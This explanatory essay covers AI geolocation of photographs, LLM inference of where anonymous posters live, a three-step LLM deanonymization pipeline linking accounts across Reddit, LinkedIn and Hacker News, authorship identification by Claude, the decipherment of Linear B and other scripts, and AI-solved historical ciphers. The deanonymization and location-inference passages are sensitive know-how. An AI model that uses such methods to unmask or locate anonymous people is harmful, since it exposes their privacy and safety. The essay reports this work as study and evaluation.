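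Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues also used unpublished photographs, mostly from Europe, in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*. Gemini 3 Pro found the exact place or city for 66 percent, came within 50 kilometres for 78 percent and named the country for 93 percent. The paper describes 100 photographs, but its percentages go up in steps of about 2.4 (39, 41, 44, 46, 49), which suggests that the scores come from only 41 photographs. If so, 66 percent is 27 photographs, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 50 to 80 percent.

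One of these unpublished photographs showed Porto Timoni, a pair of beaches on Corfu that visitors often photograph. Many pictures of the same view have been published, so tests of this kind do not show whether a model recognises the scene from similar pictures or works out the location.

Models could also memorise locations from captions. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines why models trained on pictures with text hold more geographical information than models trained on pictures alone. In a sample of 200,000 images from YFCC100M, 17 captions contained a coordinate and 17,634 named a country. Removing those images did not reduce the text-trained models' advantage, so these models had not simply memorised captions that stated the location.

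Di Gisi and colleagues tested models on photographs with and without written reasoning. The small model Gemma 3 named the right country for 76 percent of the photographs when it gave only an answer, but for 49 percent when it first had to describe the clues and reason step by step. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell only from 93 to 90 percent, a difference of one photograph if there were 41. At least for these models, getting the right answers did not depend on writing out the clues.

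A better test of a model's stated reason is to change one clue and see whether the answer changes. Alexander did this almost by accident when he gave o3 a close-up of brown river water that he had photographed on the Mekong in Thailand in 2008. The model guessed the Ganges and ranked the Mekong fourth. Its stated reason was that dams had recently turned the lower Mekong from brown to blue-green. When he ran it again and added that the picture dated from 2008, the Mekong moved to first place, although the spot o3 chose was more than 1,000 miles from the right one. The stated reason apparently affected the answer, though this was a single trial. A systematic test would paint out the bollard or road sign named in a model's explanation and run the picture again.

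Alexander's other results fit a mixture of recognition and reasoning. o3 correctly guessed that a picture of bare rocks and a homemade flag was taken just north of Gorak Shep in Nepal, an area where many trekkers take photographs. It wrongly placed his old house, which is in Michigan, in a suburb of Minneapolis, but he looked up the street it had chosen and found it uncannily like his own.

### What writing gives away

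Text contains similar clues. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich asked language models to infer traits such as location, income and sex from Reddit users' comments. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre strongly associated with Melbourne. The best model's first guess was counted as right about 85 percent of the time. The correct answers came from people who had read the same comments, so the test measured agreement with human readers more than whether the guesses were true.

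Inferences about anonymous people are often hard to check. *The frightening future (i.e. present) of AI surveillance* describes running Claude on search histories that AOL released in 2006, which covered more than 20 million searches by about 650,000 users. Claude inferred intimate traits, but because the users are anonymous, there is usually nobody to ask whether the inferences are right. In 2006, *New York Times* reporters identified one user, a widow in Georgia, from her searches, and she confirmed that they were hers.

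Anthropic had a better check for location in GeoText, a 2010 collection of Twitter posts with coordinates. It asked models to work out where 1,697 users lived from a week of their posts, with coordinates and names removed. The models could search the web, but a monitor blocked searches for users' pseudonyms or the exact words of their posts. The median error was 20.1 kilometres for Mythos Preview and 31.3 for Sonnet 5, compared with 727 for always guessing New York.

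To check whether the models were relying on memory, Anthropic gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 users. They did no better than the New York guess, which suggests that their results depended on the posts. At least one of six models reliably placed 135 of the 1,697 users within 1 kilometre of home. Ninety-five of those users had mentioned something explicit, such as a street or a college hall. The models located another 17 from clues such as dialect, local events and sports teams, and Anthropic attributed the remaining 23 mostly to luck. Searches sometimes misled the models. Two took a surname from a user's tribute to a grandmother, looked up family records, and chose a place about 90 kilometres from the user's home.

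Linking an anonymous account to a named one takes more information than finding a city. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) does it in three steps:

1. A language model extracts facts that might identify the writer, such as a job, a city or an unusual hobby.
2. A search program compares these with every candidate and picks the closest few.
3. A language model examines those candidates in detail and either names one or declines to answer.

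The tests used accounts on Reddit, LinkedIn and the technology forum Hacker News, with up to tens of thousands of candidates. In the best result, the method found 68 percent of the matches, and 90 percent of the names it gave were correct. The best method without a language model found almost no matches at that level of accuracy. With 50,000 candidates, the posts would have to supply about 19 bits of evidence, 15.6 to pick out one person and another 3.2 to reach odds of 9 to 1.

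One name in ten was still wrong, and the proportion would be higher in a collection where fewer of the anonymous accounts had a true match. The researchers also needed known answers to check the results against, so for the Hacker News test they used people who had linked their own profiles, and hid the links from the model. Someone trying to stay anonymous would probably reveal less than these users did.

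Anthropic ran a similar test on invented social-media accounts. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to analyse 37,000 words that a person would need two and a half hours just to read. Language models had written the posts, and the phrasing was repetitive and unnatural, so the test is better evidence of the time saved than of the model's accuracy.

Recognising an author by style alone is harder to assess. In *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, several writers describe giving Claude unpublished passages and asking who wrote them. Opus 4.7 often succeeded, even with the little-known writer who started the discussion. Its successor, Opus 4.8, refused more often and never named that writer, but it identified a better-known one from 500 words. Some participants suspected that Anthropic had trained the newer model not to answer. If so, its failures are poor evidence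 of what it can recognise. The people who try this also tend to have a lot of writing online. A proper test would need a fixed list of candidates, passages by people not on the list, and a count of both right and wrong names.

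## How have lost scripts been read from few surviving texts?

Scholars of lost scripts start with signs that nobody can read, sometimes in a language that nobody knows. They have to work with the corpus, which is all the text that survives in the script.

The difficulty depends on what is missing. Ferrara and Tamburini (2022), in *Advanced Techniques for the Decipherment of Ancient Scripts*, distinguish these situations:

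| Script | Language | Examples | What a decipherment needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Known | Ugaritic, Old Persian | Sounds for the signs, often from names or from a bilingual, a text in two languages |
| Known | Unknown | Etruscan, Hittite | Enough outside evidence to work out the words and grammar |
| Unknown | Unknown | Phaistos Disc | Both |

Knowing how a script sounds may not be enough to understand its texts. About 13,000 Etruscan inscriptions survive (Robinson, 2002, *Silent letters from the past*). They use a form of the Greek alphabet, so scholars can pronounce them, but most are funerary texts and no known language is close enough to explain the words. Hittite was easier because scholars could already read many texts in Akkadian, another language written in the same script.

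Linear B, used in Bronze Age Crete and Greece, at first seemed the hardest kind of script to decipher because both the script and its language were unknown.

### Linear B before anyone could pronounce it

The British archaeologist Arthur Evans began digging up Linear B tablets at Knossos, in Crete, in 1900. In 1939 an American-Greek team found about 600 more at Pylos, on the mainland. According to Ferrara and Tamburini, the decipherment was based on about 3,000 inscriptions, none of them bilingual.

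*The Decipherment of Linear B* (Chadwick, 1958) describes how much scholars learned about the script before they could pronounce any of its signs. John Chadwick worked with Michael Ventris, the English architect who deciphered Linear B, so his account is first-hand but not neutral.

Linear B has nearly 90 signs, apart from numerals and pictures. Alphabets usually have 20 to 40, and scripts with a sign for every word need thousands, so each Linear B sign probably stood for a syllable such as *ka* or *no*. Counting the signs was slow because someone who can't read a script can't easily tell a new sign from an untidy version of an old one. The American scholar Emmett Bennett published the first reliable list of signs in 1951.

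The pictures and numerals showed that the tablets were mostly lists of people, animals and goods. Where a clerk had added up a list, the word beside the sum had to mean "total". Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, showed that this word had one form for men and some animals, and another for women and other animals, so the language evidently had grammatical gender.

Kober also found groups of words that began alike and ended differently, as "box", "boxes" and "boxing" do. She concluded that the language was inflected, meaning that it changed the ends of words to show grammar. The University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* uses the Italian word for "good", masculine *buono* and feminine *buona*, to explain why this was so useful. Written in syllables, the two forms would be *bu-o-no* and *bu-o-na*. Someone who knew neither the sounds nor the meaning could still infer that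 the two final signs share a consonant.

### Ventris's grid

Ventris collected such inferences in a table he called the grid. Signs in the same row shared a consonant, and signs in the same column shared a vowel. He used several kinds of evidence to place them:

- When a word changed its ending, the old and new final signs probably shared a consonant, as in Kober's groups.
- When many masculine words formed their feminines in the same way, the final signs of the masculines probably shared a vowel. In Latin, *dominus*, *bonus* and *servus* all have a *u* in the last syllable.
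- Clerks sometimes spelled a name in two ways or corrected one sign to another. People usually confuse signs that sound alike, so the two signs probably shared a consonant or a vowel.

Part of the grid from early 1952 looked like this, with the signs replaced by the numbers scholars use for them:

| | First vowel | Second vowel | Fifth vowel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh consonant | 41 | 12 | 31 |
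| Eighth consonant | 30 | 52 | 06 |
| Ninth consonant | 73 | 15 | 80 |

The grid made the problem much smaller. Without a grid, matching 87 signs to 87 syllables takes about 440 bits of information. With a complete and correct grid of 15 rows and 5 columns, a decipherer would only have to match each row to a consonant and each column to a vowel, which takes about 47 bits. Ventris's grid had gaps and mistakes, so it saved him less.

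He still had no sounds. He guessed that some of the words that kept recurring in the Knossos lists were the names of Cretan towns, which often survive for centuries. By 1 June 1952 he had worked out two of them:

1. Sign 08 was very common at the start of words and rare elsewhere. A syllabary needs plain vowel signs mainly for words that begin with a vowel, so he took 08 to be *a*.
2. Signs 06 and 37 resembled *na* and *ti* in a later script from Cyprus that scholars could already read. That gave him *n* for the row of 06 and *i* for the column of 37. Sign 30 was where they crossed, so it was *ni*.
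3. Homer mentions Amnisos, a harbour near Knossos. A syllabary has to put a vowel between the *m* and the *n*, so the name should be something like *a-mi-ni-so*. Only one suitable word had *a* and *ni* in the right places: 08-73-30-12. Sign 73 was in the *i* column, as *mi* should be, and 12 was therefore *so*.
4. Another common name was 70-52-12. Sign 52 shared a row with *ni* and a column with *so*, so it was *no*. Sign 70 was also in the *o* column. The name was *?o-no-so*, which was surely Knossos.

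The fourth step was a good test of the others, because Ventris had placed these signs in the grid before he looked for Knossos.

The names also explained some of Kober's groups. The word for Amnisos had two longer forms, 08-73-30-41-36 and 08-73-30-41-57. Sign 41 is *si*, because it shares a row with *so* and a column with *ni*. The longer words are therefore *a-mi-ni-si-jo* and *a-mi-ni-si-ja*, which have Greek endings and mean a man and a woman of Amnisos. The American broadcaster PRI (2013) compares the place name and its longer forms to "Brooklyn" and "Brooklynite".

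### A language the experts had ruled out

Evans had taught that the people of Bronze Age Crete were not Greek and had ruled the mainland, and hardly anyone disagreed. He had even recognised the Greek word for "foal" on a Knossos tablet, but dismissed it. Because of his mistaken belief, scholars ruled out the right answer for half a century. At 18, Ventris wrote that the idea of Greek tablets rested on "a deliberate disregard for historical plausibility". He expected the language to be related to Etruscan, and he called his note of 1 June "a frivolous digression". He could recover from the same mistake because he had built the grid without assuming any particular language.

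Some of the doubts about Ventris's solution were reasonable. If the language was Greek, the clerks had spelled it very loosely. They used the same signs for *l* and *r* and left out many consonants at the ends of syllables, so *pater* ("father") became *pa-te* and *khalkos* ("bronze") became *ka-ko*. Pierre Chantraine, a leading expert on Greek, accepted the decipherment but complained that such rules made Greek words too easy to find. A. J. Beattie, professor of Greek at Edinburgh, rejected it. He suspected that Ventris had worked out the sounds from the same words he offered as proof.

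Chadwick answered with an English puzzle. Suppose a code contains the words XYZ, ZYX, XY, ZY, XYYZ and YZZ. Guessing that XYZ is GOD turns the others into DOG, GO, DO, GOOD and ODD, while guessing CAT gives TAC, CA, TA, CAAT and ATT. A wrong guess makes nonsense of the other words, so it doesn't matter which word supplied the letters. The answer is sound, although loose spelling weakens it because more wrong guesses can pass.

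A newly excavated tablet settled the matter for most scholars. In May 1953 Carl Blegen, who was digging at Pylos, wrote to Ventris that he had tried the proposed sounds on it. It was a list of vessels, with a picture beside each entry:

| Picture | Word beside it | Meaning in Greek |
|---|---|---|
| Three-legged cauldrons, with the number 2 | *ti-ri-po-de* | two tripods |
| Pot with four handles | *qe-to-ro-we* | four-eared |
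| Pot with three handles | *ti-ri-jo-we* | three-eared |
| Pot with no handles | *a-no-we* | without ears |

A random assignment of sounds to signs would make three given signs read *ti-ri-po*, Greek for a three-legged pot, about once in 660,000 tries. Even if a hundred other readings would also have passed as Greek for such a pot, the chance of a match would be about 1 in 6,600. This estimate doesn't include the evidence from the pot's handles, which Greek speakers called ears.

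The tablet was a strong and independent check on Ventris's decipherment, because Blegen's team was excavating the fragments in the same weeks that Ventris was writing his June note, and nobody could read them until someone had cleaned them. One entry did not make sense, because it has a word in the form for two objects beside the number 1. Chadwick attributed this to a clerk's mistake.

Bennett, who had been wavering, was convinced, but Beattie was not. The decipherment passed another check in 1955, when Chadwick found a broken piece in a museum storeroom in Crete that fitted a tablet with pictures of horses' heads. The piece supplied the missing first words of the two lines, *i-qo* and *o-no*, which are Greek for "horses" and "asses".

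### Scripts with a known language behind them

Scholars deciphered Ugaritic in about a year, compared with half a century for Linear B. Excavators found the first tablets in 1929 at Ras Shamra, on the Syrian coast, and Charles Virolleaud published them in 1930. The script had only 30 signs, so it was an alphabet. Matching 30 signs to 30 sounds takes 108 bits of information. Small marks separated the words, and many words were very short, as expected in a Semitic language written mostly without vowels.

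The decipherers of Ugaritic could draw on Hebrew, Phoenician and other Semitic languages that scholars already knew well. Virolleaud noticed that six signs on some bronze axes also appeared at the start of a tablet, with one extra sign in front. If the tablet was a letter to the axes' owner, the extra sign meant "to", which is *l* in Hebrew. Hans Bauer, working separately, used the fact that only a few letters in Semitic languages serve as prefixes, suffixes or one-letter words. He, Virolleaud and Édouard Dhorme soon worked out the sounds of nearly all the letters. In the 1950s, excavators found a broken tablet that listed Ugaritic letters beside Babylonian signs for their sounds, which provided a strong independent check.

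In 2022, François Desset and four colleagues claimed to have deciphered Linear Elamite from far less text. About 40 inscriptions survive in this script, which people in southern Iran used around 2000 BC. The team compared royal inscriptions on a group of silver vessels with inscriptions naming the same rulers in cuneiform, which they could already read. One of these names, Shilhaha, helped because it should end in the same sign twice.

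Critics have objected that the vessels come from a private collection and have no excavation record. They also doubt the team's claim that the script had signs only for sounds and none for whole words, which would be surprising at that date. Scholars know Elamite from later cuneiform texts, but much less well than they know Greek, so a wrong reading is harder to spot. The royal names are good evidence for many of the sounds, but the whole system still needs a check like Blegen's, in which a newly excavated text makes sense in Elamite when read with the proposed sounds.

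### How much text does a script need?

A scholar can estimate a unicity distance for a script, as for a cipher, by treating the sounds of the signs as the key. For Linear B the key is about 440 bits. Each sign could carry up to 6.4 bits. If half of that is redundant, which is only a guess, about 140 signs of text would be enough to determine the sounds.

The same calculation gives an absurd answer for the Phaistos Disc, a clay disc from Crete with about 240 impressions of 45 different signs. Matching 45 signs to 45 syllables takes 186 bits, so by the same guess a text of about 70 signs would be enough. The disc has more than three times as many. Dozens of people have claimed to read it, but nobody has shown that any of them is right.

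The calculation fails because it assumes that the decipherer knows the language and the type of script. For someone who doesn't know the language, the text has almost no redundancy, and the key they must find also includes the vocabulary and grammar. Choosing a word's meaning from 1,000 possibilities takes 10 bits, and each new word requires another choice, so the key keeps growing with the text until words start to repeat. That is one reason repetitive lists were so helpful in deciphering Linear B.

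If a script's language is related to a known one, the decipherer knows most of its vocabulary and grammar in advance. Ventris thought that without a bilingual text or recognisable names, a decipherer needed both a known related language and a large corpus. Elizabeth Barber's 1974 book *Archaeological Decipherment* estimated how much text different kinds of script require. In Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023), she says that with less text than that, nobody can prove or disprove a reading.

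### Three scripts that remain unread

| | Linear A | Phaistos Disc | Indus script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Fewer than 2,000 inscriptions | One object | 2,906 objects in a 1977 catalogue, with more found since |
| Length of texts | Mostly short inventories | About 240 signs | Usually under 5 signs |
| Different signs | About 73 for syllables | 45 | 419 by one count |
| Accepted relative of the language | None | None | None |
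| Bilingual | None | None | None |

Linear A, the older Cretan script from which Linear B developed, is the most promising of the three. The two scripts share about 60 syllable signs, so scholars can guess the sounds of much of Linear A. The language was probably not Greek, since its word for "total" is nothing like the Greek one in Linear B. Barber says that word endings in Linear A almost never change, which leaves little evidence for Kober's method to use.

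In June 2026, AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* reported that Tom Di Mino, an amateur linguist, had read the script as an extinct Semitic language and that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing his work. Others have proposed Semitic languages for Linear A since the 1950s. By Barber's reckoning, a Semitic reading needs more text to support it than most readings do. Semitic languages put the basic meaning of a word in its consonants and much of the grammar in its vowels, but each Linear A sign combines a consonant with a vowel.

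The maker of the Phaistos Disc pressed each sign into the clay with a separate punch. Nobody would probably make 45 punches for a single disc, so there may once have been others. Davis (2018), in *The Phaistos Disk*, compared its signs with similar-looking ones in Linear A and found that they were used in similar ways, which suggests that the language is the same. *Investigations into the Languages behind Cretan Hieroglyphic and Linear A* explains that the method compares which signs stand next to each other within words, so it doesn't require knowing their sounds. If Davis is right, the disc adds a text to the Linear A corpus, but it still can't be read until Linear A is deciphered.

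The Indus script comes from cities that flourished more than 4,000 years ago in what are now Pakistan and north-west India. The 1977 catalogue contains fewer than about 14,500 sign occurrences, in texts too short to show much grammar. *Rerouting Connection* (2025) counts 419 distinct signs, 113 of which occur only once. A decipherer can give such a sign any value without contradicting another text.

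The Indus signs may not even record a language. National Geographic's *Can AI Crack the Code to the Indus Script?* (2026) describes one study that compares them to coats of arms or makers' marks. In 2009 Rajesh Rao and colleagues argued that the signs resemble writing. They measured how uncertain the next sign is once the current one is known. That uncertainty is high for signs in random order and zero for signs in a fixed order. The Indus signs fall in between, as languages do.

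*On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment* (2026) argues that these measures are not specific enough to identify a language. If systems that aren't languages give the same result almost as often as languages do, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the result is weak evidence. The study doesn't estimate that ratio, so the dispute remains open.

The same researchers also took meaningless signs and had a program search for the key that made them look most like language. The program could divide most of the text into dictionary words in English, Sanskrit or Tamil, whichever the researchers chose. When they tested the keys on texts the program had not seen, the values of individual signs proved unreliable. A similar objection was soon raised to a November 2026 claim, made with Claude's help, to have read most of the Indus inscriptions.

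A writer known as Yajnadevam has used unicity distance to defend a Sanskrit reading of the Indus script. The pseudonymous critic Ugraśravas, in *How to fail at Philology*, replies that the calculation assumes the language and the type of script, both of which are in dispute. It also requires each ciphertext to have one reading under a given key, but Yajnadevam's key allows 96 readings of one short cryptogram. Choosing among 96 readings takes 6.6 bits, and the reader has to make such choices repeatedly, so this freedom grows with the length of the text, as the key of a one-time pad does. If it grows as fast as the redundancy, no number of new seals would single out one reading.

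## What has machine learning added to the reading of old texts and ciphers?

Unlike the Indus script, most unread writing lacks only one thing needed to read it. A burnt scroll may contain ordinary Greek that nobody can see, a broken inscription may be missing part of a familiar sentence, and an old cipher may be legible but have no surviving key. Machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples, has helped with all of these, though the programs need very different amounts of background knowledge.

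### Ink inside burnt scrolls

Vesuvius carbonised hundreds of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum in AD 79, and unrolling one risks destroying it. Researchers instead X-ray a scroll from many angles, trace the layers of papyrus through the resulting three-dimensional image, and flatten them on a screen. The ink is still hard to see because it is carbon-based, and burnt papyrus, which is mostly carbon, looks almost the same in an X-ray.

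In 2023 Casey Handmer, a former physicist, noticed that the ink had left a faint crackled texture on the scroll's surface. Luke Farritor, a student, trained a program to recognise this texture and found the Greek word for "purple". Youssef Nader, working separately with his own program, found the same word in the same place. Early in 2024 they and Julian Schilliger won a $700,000 prize for recovering about 2,000 letters, roughly 5 percent of the scroll.

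These programs assess patches of papyrus smaller than a letter. They contain no model of Greek, so they can't fill in expected words, and readable Greek in their output is a good independent check. A program that was picking up noise would produce blots. In June 2026 researchers in Italy announced the first complete virtual unrolling of a scroll, which The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) describes as a treatise on ethics. A scan contains billions of measurements, so this is not a case of inferring much from little data. Each measurement is nearly useless alone, like each of the power traces that together reveal a smart card's key.

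Reading old handwriting is a milder form of the same problem. An AI system transcribing 14,600 Latin pages from the medieval archives of Notre-Dame in Paris recognises 88 to 94 percent of the characters. On a page of 2,000 characters, that leaves 120 to 240 mistakes. Someone who knows Latin and the notaries' stock phrases can probably correct many of them from context.

### Filling holes in inscriptions

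Historians also use context to restore broken inscriptions. Ithaca, a program published in 2022 by Yannis Assael, Thea Sommerschield and colleagues, does this for ancient Greek. They trained it on about 78,000 inscriptions by hiding letters that are still on the stone. For each hidden letter, the program gives every letter of the alphabet a probability, and the training procedure then adjusts the program to give the true letter a higher one.

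A gap of ten letters in a Greek inscription has 24¹⁰, or about 63 trillion, possible fillings, so choosing one takes about 46 bits of information. Spelling and grammar rule out nearly all of them. Inscriptions are also very repetitive. Many Athenian decrees begin by saying that the council and the people resolved something, so a reader who has seen a few can restore "the people" after "the council and", using information that comes almost entirely from other stones.

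The researchers tested Ithaca on gaps of up to ten letters. Its top suggestion was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for historians working without it. Historians who could see its suggestions reached 72 percent, so they evidently had knowledge that the program lacked.

Researchers can test a program that restores inscriptions by hiding letters that survive, because they then know the right answer, which they don't for a real gap. A program trained on inscriptions will also favour common wording, so it is likely to do worst on an unexpected name or clause, which is often what a historian most wants to recover.

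Aeneas, which followed in 2025, restores Latin inscriptions and finds similar ones for the historian to compare. For gaps of up to ten letters, its twenty best guesses included the right text 73 percent of the time, or 58 percent when the gap's length was unknown. Choosing one of the twenty takes another 4.3 bits of information. Ithaca's 62 percent counts only the first guess, so the two scores aren't comparable.

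Twenty-three historians tried Aeneas, and in 90 percent of cases they found the similar inscriptions it retrieved a useful starting point. These inscriptions may prove more valuable than its probabilities, because a historian can look up an inscription and judge whether it is relevant, but can't do much with a probability alone.

### Matching a lost language to a known one

Ithaca and Aeneas work on texts in languages that scholars can read. A program working on a lost script needs words from another source to compare with the text, and researchers have usually supplied them from a related language.

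Suppose three words in an unknown script are ABC, CBD and BD, and a scholar suspects the language is related to Hebrew. If ABC is *mlk*, the Hebrew spelling of "king", then B is *l* and C is *k*, so CBD begins with *kl* and BD begins with *l*. One more guess, that D is *b*, explains both words, as *klb* ("dog") and *lb* ("heart").

In 2010 Benjamin Snyder, Regina Barzilay and Kevin Knight wrote a program that looks for matching letters and words between an undeciphered language and a known relative, across a whole vocabulary. They tested it with Hebrew on Ugaritic, which scholars had deciphered 80 years earlier. The program matched 29 of the 30 Ugaritic letters correctly and found the right Hebrew word for about 60 percent of the words that have a Hebrew relative.

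Jiaming Luo, Yuan Cao and Barzilay extended the approach to Linear B in 2019. Their program favours correspondences that keep the letters of a word in order and don't pair too many lost words with the same known one. Language Log's *Toward the decipherment of Harappan* reports that the program took two to three hours and matched 67.3 percent of the Linear B words to the right Greek ones, in a test limited to words that have a Greek relative.

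These are good results, but both programs started with a lot of help. Their input included lists of words in the right related language and showed where each unknown word began and ended. For Linear B, the researchers set the program to compare the words with Greek, which experts had ruled out for half a century.

In 2021 Luo and colleagues designed a program to work without much of this help. It didn't need the text to be divided into words and could compare it with several candidate languages. To make up for the missing help, they gave it general knowledge about sounds, such as that a *p* is more likely to correspond to a *b* than to a *k*. When they tried it on Iberian, a language of ancient Spain that scholars can pronounce but not understand, no candidate stood out, not even Basque. That agrees with the view of many specialists, but nobody can yet check the result.

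### A cipher whose key was the book around it

In 1653 the Scottish royalist Sir Thomas Urquhart set his readers a cipher of 64 numbers, in two lines of 32, in his book *Logopandecteision or An Introduction to the Universal Language*. He called it the Cyphral Distich (a distich is a couplet). It was still unsolved when Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, reported that the Anthropic model had deciphered it in 44 minutes without help along the way.

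The cipher follows 32 short petitions, which Urquhart called Proquiritations, and he stresses that no other number would have been as good. According to a poem printed with the cipher, an honest reader will find in it "his own heart's wishes". Many of the petitions end with a phrase such as "is the desire". The model combined these hints and tried the petitions as the key.

For the first number in a line, the reader goes to the first petition, counts that many words and writes down the first letter of the word they reach. For the second number they use the second petition, and so on. The first ten numbers work like this:

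| Petition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 5 | 3 | 27 | 38 | 32 | 14 | 21 | 8 | 66 | 8 |
| Letter | O | G | O | D | U | P | H | O | L | D |

The fifth word of the first petition begins with O, and the third word of the second begins with G. The whole line reads O GOD UPHOLD KING CHARLS THE SECOND AND. The second line uses the same petitions again and reads MAKE HIM THE SUPREME RULER OF THIS LAND.

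Earlier solvers had tried counting how often each number occurs, which was almost useless. The number 5, for example, stands for O in the first position, N in the thirteenth and S in the twentieth.

The solution is convincing because the rule leaves almost nothing to adjust. Once a solver has chosen it, the book determines all 64 letters, except that one count works only if the Latin phrase *hinc inde* is counted as a single word. By the usual estimate, 64 letters of English contain about 205 bits of redundancy. The figure is somewhat lower here because English words begin with some letters much more often than others. Even if the model had tried a billion other rules first, subtracting for those attempts would remove only 30 bits.

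Jaff also counts the 32 letters in each line as confirmation, but any rule that turns each number into one letter would give 32. The rhyme is better evidence, and so is the subject, since Urquhart supported Charles II.

The numbers contain another small check. At places 18, 30, 31 and 32, both lines need the same letter from the same petition. Urquhart used a different word for each line, and the second line's word always comes later in the petition (3 and 33, 3 and 11, 16 and 32, 6 and 42). He would do this if he took the first suitable word, then looked for another when he needed the letter again.

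That habit also explains why small numbers are more common than large ones in Urquhart's ciphers, since the first word with a given initial usually comes early in a passage. Klaus Schmeh had pointed out the pattern on ScienceBlogs in 2019, but he guessed that the small numbers stood for letters and the large ones for whole words.

In August 2019 at least one of Schmeh's readers mentioned Urquhart's remark about the number 32, the easy clue that Jaff says earlier solvers missed. By then, though, this reader was pursuing a mistaken solution based on the Latin text printed below the cipher. That text has 70 letters, and the largest number in the cipher is 70. Using the numbers to pick letters from the Latin gives ARS TENET for the first eight, which looks like a real beginning, but the rest is mostly nonsense with an occasional Latin word. Over the following weeks, readers added and subtracted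 numbers to improve the result, but each adjustment made a reading easier to find and therefore less believable.

### A second cipher and some missing pages

Urquhart's earlier book *The Jewel* (1652) contains a longer cipher of the same kind, and Claude solved most of that too. It has 285 numbers, and the book has 284 numbered pages. Each number gives the position of a word on the next page instead of in the next petition. The decoded text is an eight-line prayer for the royal family that ends AMEN, SO BE IT.

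For 231 of the 275 readable letters, the number points exactly to the first word on the page that starts with that letter. The other 44 numbers are off by one to three words, which the model attributed mostly to hyphenated words and other problems in its copy of the text. Allowing errors makes a false reading easier, but 231 exact matches are unlikely to be due to chance.

The solution has two flaws. From the 159th number onward, every count applies to the page before the expected one, and nine letters in the fifth line come out as CONERTHTO. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security (2026) checked these letters against scans of a copy in Glasgow and got the same result. The garbled letters are reassuring in one way, because a solver who was forcing the text into English would have forced them too. *Contrar to*, Scots for "contrary to", also has nine letters, matches six of these and fits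 the sentence, but it would mean that three of the numbers are wrong.

The Glasgow scans also show continuous page numbers, so a missing or repeated page in that copy can't explain the shift. The reader hadn't yet checked all 285 numbers.

The British Library's copy of *Logopandecteision* lacks the shorter cipher, and another commenter linked to a page that claimed to refute the solution. The reader who checked the Glasgow scans replied that a 1653 copy in the National Library of Scotland does have the cipher. David Oranchak, who helped solve one of the Zodiac killer's ciphers in 2020, checked both of Claude's solutions and reported in November 2026 that they appear to be correct. He could trace the shorter cipher only to an 1834 edition, the one Jaff cites, and the longer one to a 1983 edition. If someone added the couplet in 1834, Claude's reading would still be right, but Urquhart would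 not have written the couplet.

In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, Schneier (2026) remarks that the result fits his view that AI is good at work involving a lot of searching and testing. Jaff says the model performed no extraordinary feat of cryptanalysis, and that other leading models might solve the cipher if they noticed the clue. He had asked for an unsolved cipher whose answer would be easy to verify, and had steered the model away from the hardest ones, such as the last passage of *Kryptos*. The model looked at several ciphers before settling on this one, so its success doesn't show what proportion of old ciphers it could solve.

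### Napoleon's letter and a shrinking list

In 1809 Napoleon's stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, sent a letter in cipher to Marshal Marmont, who was on the eastern shore of the Adriatic, far from any other French troops. Its roughly two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters gave the positions of French and allied forces. The letter ended up in an online archive, where nobody had bothered to solve it.

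Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave GPT-6 Astra one image of the letter and one prompt, and had a solution six hours later. He said he had needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period. In Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'*, he says he trusts the result because a wrong key has practically no chance of producing text that is both coherent and historically consistent.

Church is right about signs that recur often in a text of that length, but when a sign occurs only once, several meanings may fit the sentence. The comparison with the Rosetta Stone is also misleading, because the stone gave the same text in a script that scholars could already read. The model had no parallel text and had to rely on what it had learned about French.

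Church asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, to verify the answer. Tomokiyo runs the Cryptiana website, which includes a list of unsolved historical ciphers. He told the news agency AFP in October 2026 that people using AI had solved most of the ciphers on that list since mid-September. He thought some of the rest could remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data for AI to use.

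That fits the solutions so far. Claude needed Urquhart's petitions, and GPT-6 Astra broke its Enigma message with a phrase from an already solved message. Tomokiyo said he was excited to see old problems solved but had mixed feelings because AI had made them look so easy. A fellow codebreaker told him, "I feel useless."

Programs had been improving at easier ciphers for some time. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* describes tests of an older model, GPT-5.2, on enciphered postcards, most of which used simple substitution ciphers. The model could do most of the work acceptably, including reading the handwriting.

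In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) lists what makes a historical problem suitable for AI. Experts should already have identified the problem, the evidence should be available in digital form, and, most importantly, it should be possible to prove an answer right or wrong. Ciphers usually meet the last condition, unlike most historical questions.

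In one of his own experiments, Breen asked GPT-6 Astra about *Liber Loagaeth*, a book in a supposed language of angels that the Elizabethan scholar John Dee wrote down with the help of Edward Kelley, who claimed to receive it in visions. According to the model's answer, nearly all of the book is nonsense syllables, and Kelley began repeating himself more after a certain date. Breen finds this plausible because he considers Kelley a charlatan. He may well be right, but nobody can check the finding by reading a decoded message, as they could with a solved cipher.

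### The Indus seals in Tamil and in Japanese

On 24 November 2026 Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced that he and a collaborator had used Claude to read nearly two-thirds of the Indus inscriptions. According to National Geographic, Claude first told him that the task was impossible without something like the Rosetta Stone. Raj remembered that Ventris had deciphered Linear B without one, and asked how.

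The method Raj arrived at has these steps:

1. Assume that most signs stand for whole words, and that many seals contain names and titles.
2. Divide each seal into an opening, a middle, a number and a closing.
3. Decide what each sign depicts, such as a fish.
4. Translate that word into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda (a family of languages spoken mainly in eastern India), and see which language's personal names fit the seals best.

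Tamil came first. The study gives meanings for 150 signs, which account for 86 percent of the legible sign occurrences.

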